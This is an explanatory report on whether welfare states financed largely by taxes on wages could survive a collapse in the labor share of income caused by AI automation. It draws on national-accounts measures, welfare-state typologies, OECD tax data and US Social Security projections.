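# Welfare states and a collapse in the labor share of income

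## What is the labor share, and what would its collapse mean for a welfare state?

A welfare state is the set of public programs through which a government pays pensions, supports people who are ill or out of work, and provides services such as health care and education. Most welfare states raise much of their money from wages. Workers pay income tax, and both workers and employers pay social contributions, a percentage of earnings that the law reserves for particular benefits. This suits an economy in which most income is pay for work.

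The labor share is the part of an economy's income or value added that people receive as pay for work. The rest is mostly profit, interest, rent, depreciation and taxes. Artificial intelligence (AI) could lower the labor share by doing work that people now do for wages. This would shift income from workers to the owners of software, data centers and other capital. The wages that are taxed to fund the welfare state would then shrink relative to the economy, and they might also shrink in absolute terms.

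How much harm this did would depend on a country's welfare state architecture, meaning what it taxes, who qualifies for benefits and how it sets them. Four matter most here. In a contribution-financed system, earmarked charges on earnings pay for benefits that depend on a person's contribution record. These systems are usually pay-as-you-go, meaning this year's contributions pay for this year's benefits. A tax-financed universal system uses general taxes to pay people according to residence or need. A provident fund puts a percentage of each member's wages into a compulsory individual savings account. A public wealth fund is a state-owned portfolio of assets whose returns pay for public spending or dividends.

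### Measuring the labor share

To measure the labor share, statisticians start from compensation of employees. *Annual national accounts* (Eurostat, 2025) defines this as wages and salaries, in cash or in kind, plus employers' social contributions. The labor share therefore includes payroll charges such as an employer's payments into a pension scheme, even though workers don't receive them in their pay.

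The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* release (2026) gives the most quoted American figure, a labor share of 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That series covers nonfarm businesses, about three quarters of the economy. For the whole economy, employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That share is on track to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929.

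These numbers depend heavily on convention. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis by DiSalvo and York for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, breaks down each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. Employees received 50.4 cents. After-tax corporate profits, interest and rents made up nearly 17 cents, and the income of proprietorships and partnerships 6.7 cents. Nearly another 17 cents was depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software. The remaining 9.8 cents went to taxes on production, imports and corporate income.

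The first difficulty in measuring the labor share is how to count the income of the self-employed. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay and partly a return on the shop, and accounts don't separate the two. Counting all self-employment income as labor income would raise the American labor share from 50.4 to 57.1 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that proprietors earn the average hourly compensation of employees for each hour they work, and treats the rest of their income as capital income. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method now assigns about half of what proprietors earn to capital, whereas in 1990 it assigned less than a fifth. Some of the decline in the official labor share therefore comes from the way the Bureau divides proprietors' income.

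Depreciation matters more. Leaving it out of the denominator raises the labor share from 50.4 percent to about 61 percent, and leaving out the taxes as well raises it to 68.3 percent of net income. Housing has a smaller effect. The national accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would pay to live in their own homes, which makes up 3.6 cents of each dollar. Without it, the labor share would be about 52.3 percent. Housing can also distort the trend. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites work by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who attributed much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and markups, and less to productive capital.

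In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) put employee pay in the European Union at 51.9 percent of value added in 2023. They count all self-employment income as capital income, which lowers the measured labor share most in countries such as Greece and Italy.

| Measure | Labor share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nonfarm business, with imputed pay for proprietors | 52.7% | Q3 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
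| US employee pay, share of gross domestic income | 49.6% | Q3 2026 | International Business Times |
| US employee pay, share of net income | 68.3% | Q2 2026 | DiSalvo and York |
| EU employee pay, share of value added | 51.9% | 2023 | Bastani and colleagues |
| EU employee pay, share of GDP | 47.9% | 2024 | Eurostat |

DiSalvo and York conclude that talk of a record low is misleading, because labor's 68.3 percent of net income is close to the 69 percent of the late 1940s. But labor's share was about 75 percent in the 1970s, and the part of net income that clearly belongs to capital has risen from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent. Their argument about the level seems stronger than their argument about the trend, because a government can't spend depreciation on pensions. The income it could tax in place of wages is therefore much smaller than the "half" attributed to capital in headlines.

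### How large past declines have been

The official measure of the American labor share was 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It has fallen about 11 points in the little over 26 years since. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

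The decline has been smaller elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues cite an estimate that the global corporate labor share fell by about 5 points between 1975 and 2012, and they put the historical pace at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. In the EU, employee pay rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of GDP between 2004 and 2024, according to Eurostat. Some member countries saw much larger changes. Latvia's share rose from 39.8 to 55.4 percent, while Ireland's fell from 38.0 to 28.5 percent. The Irish drop is a poor guide to how workers there fared, because multinational companies' activities inflated the country's GDP from 2015 onward.

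AI is also a poor explanation for most of the American decline so far. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the decline largely to older automation, cost discipline and capital spending. He also sees nothing that would stop the share from falling below 50 percent. In the worked cases below, "collapse" means a fall from 60 to 30 percent. That would take about 70 years at the American pace since 2000, and 150 years or more at the historical pace that Bastani and colleagues give. Anyone who expects it within a few decades has to believe that AI will affect the labor share differently than earlier technologies did.

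### A falling share and a falling wage bill

The wage bill is all the wages and salaries paid in an economy, in money. It equals output multiplied by the labor share, so it can grow while the labor share falls, provided output grows fast enough. (The worked cases ignore the difference between wages and total compensation.)

In the United States, pay has grown in recent years, but more slowly than profits. Long (2026), who argues against alarm in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, a piece for a technology policy think tank, calculates that wages and salaries rose by 68 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while after-tax corporate profits rose by 113 percent. In the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, for the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose by 4.2 percent and hours by 0.2 percent, which implies that total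 compensation rose by about 4.4 percent. After inflation, hourly compensation rose by only 0.7 percent. Still, a payroll charge at an unchanged rate would have brought in more money than the year before.

Two examples illustrate these possibilities. Both use constant prices and start with output of 100, a labor share of 60 percent and pensions costing 12. In the growth case, output doubles and the labor share halves, so the wage bill stays at 60. In the shrinking-payroll case, the labor share also halves but output rises by only a quarter, so the wage bill falls by more than a third, to 37.5.

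| | Start | Growth case | Shrinking-payroll case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 125 |
| Labor share | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Wage bill | 60 | 60 | 37.5 |
| All other income | 40 | 140 | 87.5 |
| Revenue from a 20% charge on the wage bill | 12 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Pensions of 12, as a share of output | 12% | 6% | 9.6% |

The cases are illustrations, not forecasts, and have no dates. For simplicity, they treat the whole wage bill as taxable payroll, the part on which governments charge contributions. In practice, ceilings and exemptions make taxable payroll smaller. In the growth case, doubling output over 30 years would require growth of about 2.3 percent a year, which rich countries have managed before, but it would be new for none of the gain to reach the wage bill.

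### Why economists disagree about a collapse

Much of the current work treats production as a long list of tasks, of which machines can do a fraction *I*. In the version that Bastani and colleagues use, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so the labor share of a sector is 1 − *I*. They set *I* at 0.539 for the EU's private sector and 0.224 for public services. Under full automation, *I* rises to 1 and the labor share falls to zero. The largest shock Bastani and colleagues study is smaller, raising *I* by 10 percentage points.

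Wages can rise while the labor share falls. In this model, if investors can supply as much capital as firms want at a given price, automation makes production cheaper and raises demand for the tasks people still do, which raises wages. If the stock of capital is fixed, wages fall in the main scenario. Rising wages lead toward the growth case and falling wages toward the shrinking-payroll case, so a forecast of the labor share alone is of little use for predicting a pension system's revenue.

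Economists who doubt that the share will collapse often point to bottlenecks: tasks that machines cannot do and that production cannot do without. Wossnig's production function allows for this through *e*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machine tasks can stand in for human ones. When workers and owners of capital each earn their marginal product, the function implies

labor income ÷ capital income = ((1 − *I*) ÷ *I*)^(1/*e*) × (labor ÷ capital)^((*e* − 1)/*e*),

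where labor and capital are measured in units of effective input. Take *e* = 0.5, so that the two are poor substitutes, and suppose that people do half the tasks and that the inputs are equal. Each side then earns half of all income. If capital doubles and *I* stays put, labor's share *rises* to two thirds, because human work has become the scarce ingredient. With *e* = 2 the result reverses, and quadrupling the capital stock cuts labor's share from a half to a third.

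The protection lasts only as long as the bottleneck does. In the same example with *e* = 0.5, raising *I* from a half to three quarters cuts the ratio of labor income to capital income to one ninth of its previous level, and capital would have to grow ninefold to restore it. The dispute is therefore about whether people will keep doing some essential tasks, and how fast the others will be automated.

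Spending patterns also affect the labor share. As wages rise, labor-intensive services become more expensive relative to goods, and people who still want them spend a larger part of their income on them. Bastani and colleagues calculate that a 10-point rise in private-sector automation would lower the EU labor share by almost 10 points if governments held public services fixed, and by about 8 if they hired enough people for services to keep up with demand.

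Another argument is that technology creates work as well as destroying it. Barr offers some evidence for this in a speech reported by the news agency IANS in *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026). He says that AI has displaced few workers so far and that some entirely new occupations have appeared. He adds that labor's share could still fall if a few AI companies captured most of the returns. New occupations support the labor share only where people can do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines, and past experience cannot show whether that will hold for a technology that can do a growing range of tasks.

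Given this uncertainty, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine four scenarios for the United States over 30 years in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In the mildest, everyone's income rises by the same proportion. In the most severe, the number of workers falls by 6 percent and all the additional income goes to owners of capital. They decline to assign probabilities to the scenarios, which seems right because the outcome depends heavily on tasks that AI cannot yet do.

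### Four tests of survival

A welfare state could survive a collapse in the labor share in some respects and fail in others, so this report uses four tests to compare welfare state designs. Solvency means revenue covers benefits over time without debt growing faster than the economy. Adequacy means benefits keep recipients at a decent standard of living, judged both by what the money buys and by how other people live. Coverage means the people who need support qualify for it, including those who have done little or no paid work. Political durability means voters, governments and courts keep the system in place once it becomes expensive or unpopular.

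Indexation, the rule that links benefits to prices, wages or output over time, can keep a program solvent while making its benefits less adequate. American Social Security, the federal pension program, sets new pensions in line with wages but then raises them only with prices. Dynan and colleagues therefore project that faster growth would improve the federal budget, partly because retirees would fall behind workers. They ask whether the public would see this as the program's intended structure or as a breach of the contract between generations. The ambiguity is greater in the growth case, where a 20 percent charge still pays for pensions of 12. These pensions buy as much as before and have kept pace with the wage bill, but they have fallen from 12 to 6 percent of output. Whether they are adequate depends on whether one compares retirees with workers or with everyone, including owners of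 capital.

A contribution-financed welfare system can look financially healthy while failing to cover people. If fewer people find steady work, fewer build up a contribution record, and the system eventually owes less in benefits. Wossnig's simulations show the opposite failure, in which a state promises everyone a basic income on too small a tax base and its debt grows out of control.

Political durability is the hardest to judge from a budget. In the shrinking-payroll case, a government could keep pensions at 12 by raising the charge from 20 to 32 percent of wages. The budget would balance and no pensioner would lose anything, but workers' wages after the charge would have fallen from 48 to 25.5.

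## How do welfare states differ in who pays and who qualifies?

Only a government that funds pensions through a payroll charge faces the choice of raising that charge from 20 to 32 percent. Many countries fund pensions this way, following a pattern that Chancellor Otto von Bismarck set in Germany in the 1880s. Others rely mainly on general taxes, an approach scholars usually name after William Beveridge, who wrote a report on social insurance for the British government in 1942. The Bismarck and Beveridge models differ somewhat from the two men's actual plans.

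### Bismarck and Beveridge

Bismarck's government introduced compulsory insurance for sickness in 1883, industrial accidents in 1884, and old age and disability in 1889. According to the Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck*, he wanted to keep workers productive and to head off more radical socialist demands. *Bismarck and the social question* describes his policy as opportunist, driven more by political than social motives.

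Under the sickness law, workers on low incomes had to take out insurance. They paid two thirds of the cost and their employers paid the rest, according to the Deutschlandmuseum, a museum of German history. A sick worker received half of normal earnings for up to thirteen weeks, along with medical care. The right to the benefit came from having a job. At first the laws covered only the top layers of the blue-collar workforce, according to Country Studies' *Social Insurance and Welfare Programs*. The government also used taxes to pay part of the cost of pensions. In *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare State*, the Danish sociologist Esping-Andersen (1990) argues that Bismarck promoted this supplement to make workers loyal to the monarchy.

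In *Social Insurance and Allied Services* (1942), Beveridge started from surveys of poverty in British towns, which found that between three quarters and five sixths of it came from interrupted or lost earnings. He proposed to cover the whole population, including the self-employed and housewives, and to pay everyone the same subsistence benefit whatever they had earned before.

Beveridge proposed to charge contributions rather than rely mainly on general taxes. He believed that the British wanted "benefit in return for contributions, rather than free allowances from the State". Under his report's *Plan for Social Security*, rich and poor in the same insurance class would pay the same flat contribution, and the better-off would pay more only through the taxes that funded the state's share. He contrasted this with New Zealand, which had recently introduced contributions that rose with income.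 He called them in effect an income tax reserved for one service.

The revenue from a flat contribution depends on how many people contribute, not on what they earn. If wages halved and everyone kept their job, Beveridge's fund would collect as much as before, but the charge would take twice the share of each worker's pay. If half the contributors lost their jobs, the fund would lose about half of its contributions. In *Maintenance Of Employment*, another part of the report, Beveridge made preventing mass unemployment a condition of the whole scheme, because unemployment raises spending on benefits and reduces the income that pays for them. His budget allowed for unemployment of about 8.5 percent among insured employees.

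Later writers simplified both plans, and Bonoli summarizes the current usage in *Classifying Welfare States* (1997). In this usage, a Bismarckian system maintains employees' incomes. Contributions pay for earnings-related benefits, and people qualify by having contributed. A Beveridgean system tries to prevent poverty in the whole population. Taxes pay for flat-rate benefits, and people qualify through residence or need. Bonoli points out that this misdescribes Beveridge, who preferred contributions and disliked means tests.

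### What the main typologies explain

Esping-Andersen wanted to know why countries at similar levels of wealth had built such different welfare states. Earlier researchers had compared social spending, which he thought misleading. Austria, for example, spent heavily on benefits for privileged civil servants, and British spending rose under Margaret Thatcher almost entirely because unemployment was high. He sorted countries into three regimes instead:

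- Liberal regimes, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, rely on means tests and modest benefits, and leave the middle class to buy private insurance.
- Corporatist regimes, such as Germany, France, Austria and Italy, attach rights to occupation and status. France and Italy each had more than a hundred separate pension schemes.
- Social democratic regimes, chiefly Norway and Sweden, include everyone in one system with benefits good enough to satisfy the middle class.

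His explanation was political. In Scandinavia, workers' parties formed alliances with small farmers and later won over white-collar employees. In Germany and Italy, much of agriculture depended on hired labor, and landowners saw unions as a threat.

His best-known measure is an index of decommodification, the degree to which people can keep a socially acceptable standard of living without relying on the market. The index covers pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefits. A country scores higher if its benefits replace more of a worker's earnings, are easier to qualify for, or cover more people. In 1980 the scores ran from 13.0 in Australia to 39.1 in Sweden, with Germany at 27.7.

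We can learn a lot from this about what a person out of work can expect, but little about where the money comes from. The pension score accounts for how much of the cost individuals pay themselves, but it doesn't distinguish pensions that employers finance through payroll contributions from those the treasury finances from general taxes. Bonoli objects that the Netherlands, which relied on social insurance, ended up in the same group as Denmark, which relied on taxes. A welfare state with a high score may even depend heavily on wages. Esping-Andersen wrote that the social democratic model was "entirely dependent" on full employment, since it needs as many people as possible paying taxes and as few as possible living on transfers.

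Newer data do not fill this gap. *Welfare state decommodification in 18 OECD countries* (Scruggs and Allan, 2006) reproduced the original results quite closely from the same program features. *Fifty years of welfare state generosity* (Scruggs and Ramalho Tafoya, 2022) covers 21 countries over several decades, but it too measures how generous programs are.

Bonoli placed 16 European countries on a chart with social spending as a share of GDP on one axis and the share of that spending financed by contributions on the other. Among the high spenders, the Nordic countries relied on taxes, while France and Germany relied on contributions. Among the lower spenders, Britain and Ireland leaned toward taxes, while Greece and Spain leaned toward contributions. He meant the chart to show both whether welfare states were growing or shrinking and whether their ways of organizing welfare were converging.

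The contribution share is the best single indicator in these typologies of how exposed a welfare state is to a falling labor share, but it leaves out other taxes on wages. A country that funds pensions from income tax may have no payroll charge and still get most of the money from workers. Bonoli also warns that contributions mean different things in different countries, since in Britain they did not usually entitle people to earnings-related benefits.

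The spending axis is a poor guide to exposure too. Sowula (2023), in *The end of welfare states as we know them*, notes that spending ratios depend on the number of people in need and the size of the economy, as well as on the benefits governments promise. In the growth case, a country would move down Bonoli's spending axis even if it didn't cut pensions.

East Asia fitted none of these schemes well. In *Productivist Welfare Capitalism*, Holliday (2000) proposed a fourth regime for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, arguing that their governments subordinated social policy to economic growth. He found that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gave some social rights to productive workers, while Hong Kong left more to the market and Singapore directed people to provide for themselves.

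Holliday's category is based on the purpose of social policy, and it includes countries with very different financial arrangements. Japan pools contributions in social insurance, while members of Singapore's Central Provident Fund can withdraw no more than they and their employers have put in, plus interest. If wages fell, Japan's insurance schemes would be short of revenue for benefits already promised, while members of Singapore's fund would have smaller savings. The category may also be out of date. By 2005 Holliday was writing that reforms after the Asian financial crisis had raised doubts about the productivist account.

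### Three choices that determine exposure

How well a welfare state would cope with a collapse in the labor share depends partly on what the government taxes, what qualifies a person for benefits, and what those benefits are indexed to.

The tax base determines how much revenue falls when income moves from workers to owners. Revenue from a percentage charge on wages depends on taxable payroll, and revenue from Beveridge's flat charge on the number of contributors. Taxes on all income or on consumption also reach people who live on profits, though how much they raise from this group depends on exemptions and enforcement.

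The entitlement rule determines who can claim benefits when work becomes scarce. In France in the 1990s, according to Bonoli, contribution rules excluded many young and long-term unemployed people from social insurance. Such people still qualify under residence rules, so the number of claimants doesn't fall when employment does. Under a means test, the number of claimants rises as incomes fall. With individual accounts, the state owes each member only what that member has saved, and a person with no wages saves nothing.

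Indexation determines whether spending falls with revenue. Suppose the number of pensioners stays the same and pensions cost 12 at the start, as in the worked cases.

| | Growth case | Shrinking-payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if pensions follow prices | 12 | 12 |
| Cost if pensions follow the wage bill | 12 | 7.5 |
| Cost if pensions follow output | 24 | 15 |
| Revenue from a 20% charge on the wage bill | 12 | 7.5 |
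| Revenue from a 12% tax on all output | 24 | 15 |

A system that taxes the wage bill and ties pensions to it balances in both cases, but in the shrinking-payroll case it does so by cutting pensions by more than a third. If pensions follow prices instead, the same tax leaves a gap of 4.5. A government that promised pensioners a constant share of output would be short by 12 in the growth case, even though the economy had doubled. The tax on output covers all three promises, but no real tax reaches every part of output, which includes, for example, depreciation.

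Real pension formulas rarely follow the wage bill itself. After the war, Germany introduced pensions that rose with gross wages, according to a 2012 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of the German parliament. Rules of this kind usually refer to average pay. If the wage bill fell from 60 to 37.5 because every worker earned less, pensions linked to average pay would fall with it. If it fell because more than a third of workers lost their jobs and the rest kept their pay, average pay would not change, so pensions would still cost 12 while the charge would bring in only 7.5.

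### Four architectures and nine countries

The four architectures combine these choices differently. Contribution-financed systems usually tie pensions to past earnings, while tax-financed universal systems pay a rate set by law. A provident fund pays members whatever their savings have grown to. A public wealth fund provides only a source of money, so the government still has to decide who qualifies and how much they get.

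For the main public pensions in nine countries, the choices look roughly like this:

| Country | What pays for it | What earns the pension | What the pension follows | Closest architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Wages, with a subsidy from taxes | Contribution record | Wages | Contribution-financed |
| France | Wages, with some taxes | Contribution record | Prices | Contribution-financed |
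| United States | Wages up to a ceiling | Contribution record | Wages until retirement, then prices | Contribution-financed |
| Sweden | Wages, with taxes for a minimum pension | Contribution record; residence for the minimum | Average wages | Contribution-financed, within a universal welfare state |
| Denmark | General taxes | Residence | Wages | Tax-financed universal |
| New Zealand | General taxes | Residence | Prices, with a floor tied to wages | Tax-financed universal |
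| Australia | General taxes; wages for savings accounts | Residence and need; own savings | Prices and wages; investment returns | Tax-financed, with accounts like a provident fund |
| Singapore | Wages up to a ceiling | Own savings | Interest under a government rule | Provident fund |
| Norway | Wages, general taxes and returns on the state's oil fund | Residence and earnings record | Wages and prices | Tax-financed universal, with a public wealth fund |

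How Sweden is classified depends heavily on the choice of typology. It had the highest decommodification score in 1980, and Esping-Andersen treats it as one of the two clearest social democratic cases. But its main pension now depends on contributions from earnings, so on that program it is more like Germany than Denmark. Esping-Andersen lists Denmark both among the countries that came close to the liberal model and among the social democratic ones.

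Most countries also use different designs for different risks. When Esping-Andersen wrote, unemployment insurance in Denmark and Sweden was still essentially voluntary. In the United States, Social Security bases pensions on contribution records, though it redistributes toward low earners. Federal and state general revenue funds Medicaid, which covers health care for people with low incomes and requires no contributions. If many Americans lost their jobs, Social Security would collect less in payroll taxes, and more people would become poor enough to qualify for Medicaid. Congress would then face both a shortfall in a program with its own earmarked tax and a larger bill for one that competes with the rest of the budget.

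Countries rarely switch from one type of welfare system to another all at once. After the Second World War, governments in France and Italy tried to introduce universal systems modeled on Beveridge's report. According to Bonoli, they largely failed because civil servants, the self-employed and other groups either already had satisfactory schemes or felt too secure to share risks with everyone else. Half a century later, the countries that had started with Bismarckian insurance still relied on contributions much more than those that had chosen universal systems.

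## How much welfare funding depends on wages, and has that base already shrunk?

Bonoli compared countries by the share of social spending that contributions finance. Countries fall into much the same groups in recent tax data, but the data also show how much some countries with few or no contributions still depend on wages.

Social contributions made up 25.5 percent of tax revenue on average in 2023 among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, according to its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Personal income tax made up another 23.7 percent, and in most countries it comes mainly from earnings.

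In the table, every column after the first is a percentage of total tax revenue in 2023.

| Country | Tax revenue, % of GDP | Social contributions | Personal income tax | The two together | Received by social security funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 35.1 | 42.6 | 10.8 | 53.4 | 41.5 |
| Japan | 33.7 | 39.1 | 18.3 | 57.4 | 39.1 |
| Germany | 37.3 | 38.4 | 26.4 | 64.8 | 38.4 |
| France | 43.9 | 33.2 | 21.5 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
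| Netherlands | 39.3 | 31.3 | 23.3 | 54.6 | 31.3 |
| United States | 25.6 | 23.5 | 40.0 | 63.5 | 23.5 |
| Sweden | 41.7 | 21.5 | 26.9 | 48.4 | 12.3 |
| Denmark | 44.0 | 0.2 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 0.0 |
| New Zealand | 33.7 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| OECD average | 33.7 | 25.5 | 23.7 | 49.2 | 24.0 |

Contributions alone range from zero to 43 percent across these countries. Adding personal income tax narrows the range to between 42 and 65 percent and places Denmark above Slovakia.

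The combined figure is only a rough measure of taxes on labor. Personal income tax also falls on pensions, rents, dividends and capital gains, so it is too high for most countries. It is too low where the government charges a payroll tax that counts as neither a contribution nor an income tax, and Sweden is the main example. The OECD's residual category, which includes payroll taxes, makes up 12.7 percent of Swedish revenue, compared with an average of 2.6 percent, mostly because Swedish employers pay a general levy on wages on top of their contributions. Adding it would bring Sweden's total to about 61 percent.

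The last column roughly shows how much governments use other taxes to pay for social insurance. French social security funds receive 55 percent of all tax revenue, but contributions make up only 33 percent. Other taxes supply the difference, which is almost 10 percent of GDP. In Germany the funds receive exactly what contributions bring in, but that figure understates the role of general taxes because the federal government also subsidizes pensions from its own revenue. New Zealand has no social security funds and pays for all its benefits from general taxes.

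### A levy's name and its base

A levy's legal name doesn't reliably show what it taxes. Denmark collects almost no social contributions, but it gets a larger share of its revenue from personal income tax than any other OECD country. Part of this is an 8 percent charge on gross earnings called the labor market contribution, which statisticians count as income tax even though it works much like a payroll charge.

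Whether employers or employees formally pay contributions makes little difference to the base. In Estonia, employers' contributions bring in 32.6 percent of tax revenue and employees' contributions less than 5 percent. In Lithuania, employees' contributions bring in 24.4 percent, but both countries are taxing wages. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, the annual report on American Social Security's finances, assumes that total compensation does not depend on how employers divide it, so any rise in employers' contributions comes out of wages.

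Some compulsory charges on wages don't appear in tax statistics. Chile's social contributions make up only 5.6 percent of its tax revenue, but compulsory payments to private providers supply 83.6 percent of its earmarked funding for social insurance benefits. Counting such earmarked payments raises the country's ratio of taxes to GDP from 20.6 to 26.6 percent. Singapore is not an OECD member, but its provident fund contributions would not count as taxes under the OECD's definition, which excludes payments that bring the payer a proportionate benefit. Singapore would therefore look much less dependent on wages than Germany in tax statistics, even though provident fund members' retirement savings also come from wages.

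If the labor share halved while tax rates stayed the same, Germany would lose revenue worth about 11 percent of GDP, and Denmark about 9 percent. This rough calculation assumes that three quarters of personal income tax and all social contributions come from earnings. Denmark would recover some of the loss if the income moved to people who pay Danish income tax on their dividends and interest. Germany would also recover some through its income tax, but little through social contributions, because they aren't charged on most capital income.

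### Revenue from wages has held up

So far, governments haven't lost this revenue, and if anything, rich countries have recently become more dependent on wages. Social contributions averaged 4.5 percent of GDP across the OECD in 1965, 8.4 percent in 2000 and 8.8 percent in 2023. Personal income tax fell from 9.3 percent of GDP in 1990 to 7.2 percent in 2010, but has since risen to 8.2 percent. Total tax revenue reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, which the OECD (2025) attributed to higher revenue from labor taxes. In the same year, revenue from taxes on goods and services fell as a share of GDP in 22 countries, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*.

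The long-run averages partly reflect changes in which countries are included. They weight every country equally, and several Eastern European countries with high contributions and low income taxes entered the data during the 1990s, which raised the average for contributions and lowered it for income tax.

A more basic problem is that a government can collect the same share of GDP from a shrinking base by raising its rates. The OECD attributes the 2024 record partly to increases in social contributions and a recovery in real wages.

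Germany's contribution revenue has roughly kept pace with its economy. Contributions came to about 14.3 percent of GDP in 2023. Social security funds received 39.0 percent of tax revenue in 1995 and 38.4 percent in 2023, while total tax revenue rose from 36.0 percent of GDP in 2000 to 37.3 percent in 2023. But this doesn't establish that contributory income, the earnings on which members pay, has also kept pace, because contribution rates changed over that period. Governments cut the pension contribution from 20.3 to 18.6 percent of wages and raised the contributions for health and long-term care.

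### How American taxable payroll has eroded

The American data allow a cleaner test, because the rate of Social Security tax that employers pay has stayed at 6.2 percent since 1990. Revenue since then has depended mainly on taxable payroll, which we can break down as follows:

taxable payroll ÷ GDP = (labor compensation ÷ GDP) × (earnings ÷ labor compensation) × (covered earnings ÷ earnings) × (taxable payroll ÷ covered earnings).

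Covered earnings are earnings from jobs covered by Social Security, which now include nearly all jobs. The other three ratios have fallen since the 1960s or 1980s, but at different times and for different reasons.

The last ratio depends on the ceiling above which earnings are exempt. The ceiling rises with average wages, so when the highest earners' pay grows faster than average, more of it escapes the tax. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) gives the share of covered earnings that was taxable in each year:

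| Year | Taxable share of covered earnings |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 89.6% |
| 1990 | 86.8% |
| 2000 | 82.6% |
| 2010 | 84.0% |
| 2019 | 83.1% |
| 2021 | 80.4% |
| 2024 | 83.3% |

The decline in the taxable share of earnings between 1983 and 2000 reduced the program's base by about 8 percent. The actuaries attribute the decline to several developments that concentrated earnings at the top, including stock options and the growth of finance. That figure somewhat overstates the loss, because the Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent, which led some high earners to start reporting income as earnings when it had previously been outside the system. This lowered the taxable share without removing anything from taxable payroll. Since 2000 the share has mostly moved with the business cycle.

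The second ratio fell because employers paid a growing share of compensation in forms not subject to the payroll tax. Employer-sponsored health insurance rose from 1.7 percent of compensation in 1969 to 5.3 percent in 1990 and 7.1 percent in 2009. Employers' contributions to government social insurance rose from 3.9 to 6.2 percent between 1969 and 1990, so the payroll tax itself reduced the wages it was charged on. Employers' pension contributions showed no clear trend. Most of the fall in the ratio had happened by 1990, and health insurance took up a smaller share of compensation in 2020–2024 than in 2009–2015.

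The first ratio is the labor share, which here includes all the income of the self-employed. It averaged 62.1 percent of GDP from 1969 to 2019 and 60.4 percent from 2007 to 2019, and the Social Security Administration estimates it at 58.0 percent for 2025. Of the three ratios, only this one has clearly fallen in recent years, and AI would affect the program most directly through it.

Together these ratios explain part of the gap between productivity and pay. The rest comes from shorter working hours and from consumer prices rising faster than the prices of what the economy produces. The table gives average annual changes in percent, along with the long-run assumptions of the Trustees, the board that reports to Congress on the program.

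| | 1974–1999 | 1999–2024 | Assumed, 2035–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 1.54 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| Labor compensation relative to GDP | −0.09 | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| Earnings relative to compensation | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Hours worked per week | 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Output prices relative to consumer prices | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.34 |
| Average real earnings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.15 |

The falling labor share accounted for less than a fifth of the gap between productivity and real earnings in the first 25 years, and about two fifths in the second 25.

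### What the Trustees assume

In their central projection, the Trustees expect the labor share to recover from 58.0 percent of GDP in 2025 to 61.2 percent in 2035, then stay about the same until 2100. This recovery alone adds about half a percentage point a year to wage growth over the first decade. According to the Social Security Administration, the Trustees believe the split of output between labor and capital tends to stabilize in the long run.

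The Trustees have some grounds for this assumption. The ratio has moved in both directions before, rising by 0.43 percent a year between 1990 and 2001, and 61.2 percent is about midway between its 50-year average and its average over the last full business cycle. But the assumption is optimistic, given that the official labor share for nonfarm businesses is at its lowest since 1947. If compensation stayed at 58.0 percent of GDP, taxable payroll in 2035 would be about 5 percent smaller than the Trustees project for the same GDP, and the trust funds would run out sooner.

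The alternative projections barely test the assumption. The Trustees publish optimistic and pessimistic sets of assumptions alongside the central one, and even in the pessimistic set the labor share recovers to 60.5 percent. None of the three has the labor share staying at its current level or falling. If compensation instead shrank relative to GDP after 2035 by 0.34 percent a year, as it did from 1999 to 2024, it would be about 49 percent of GDP by 2100, still far above the 30 percent in the worked cases of a collapse.

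The Trustees are more cautious about the other two ratios. They assume the taxable share of covered earnings will fall to 82.5 percent by 2035, with a range from 81.0 to 84.0 percent. The Congressional Budget Office expects a somewhat larger decline, to 81.3 percent by 2055. The Trustees also expect untaxed benefits to start growing again, so that wages fall from 82.4 percent of employee compensation in 2025 to 76.4 percent in 2100.

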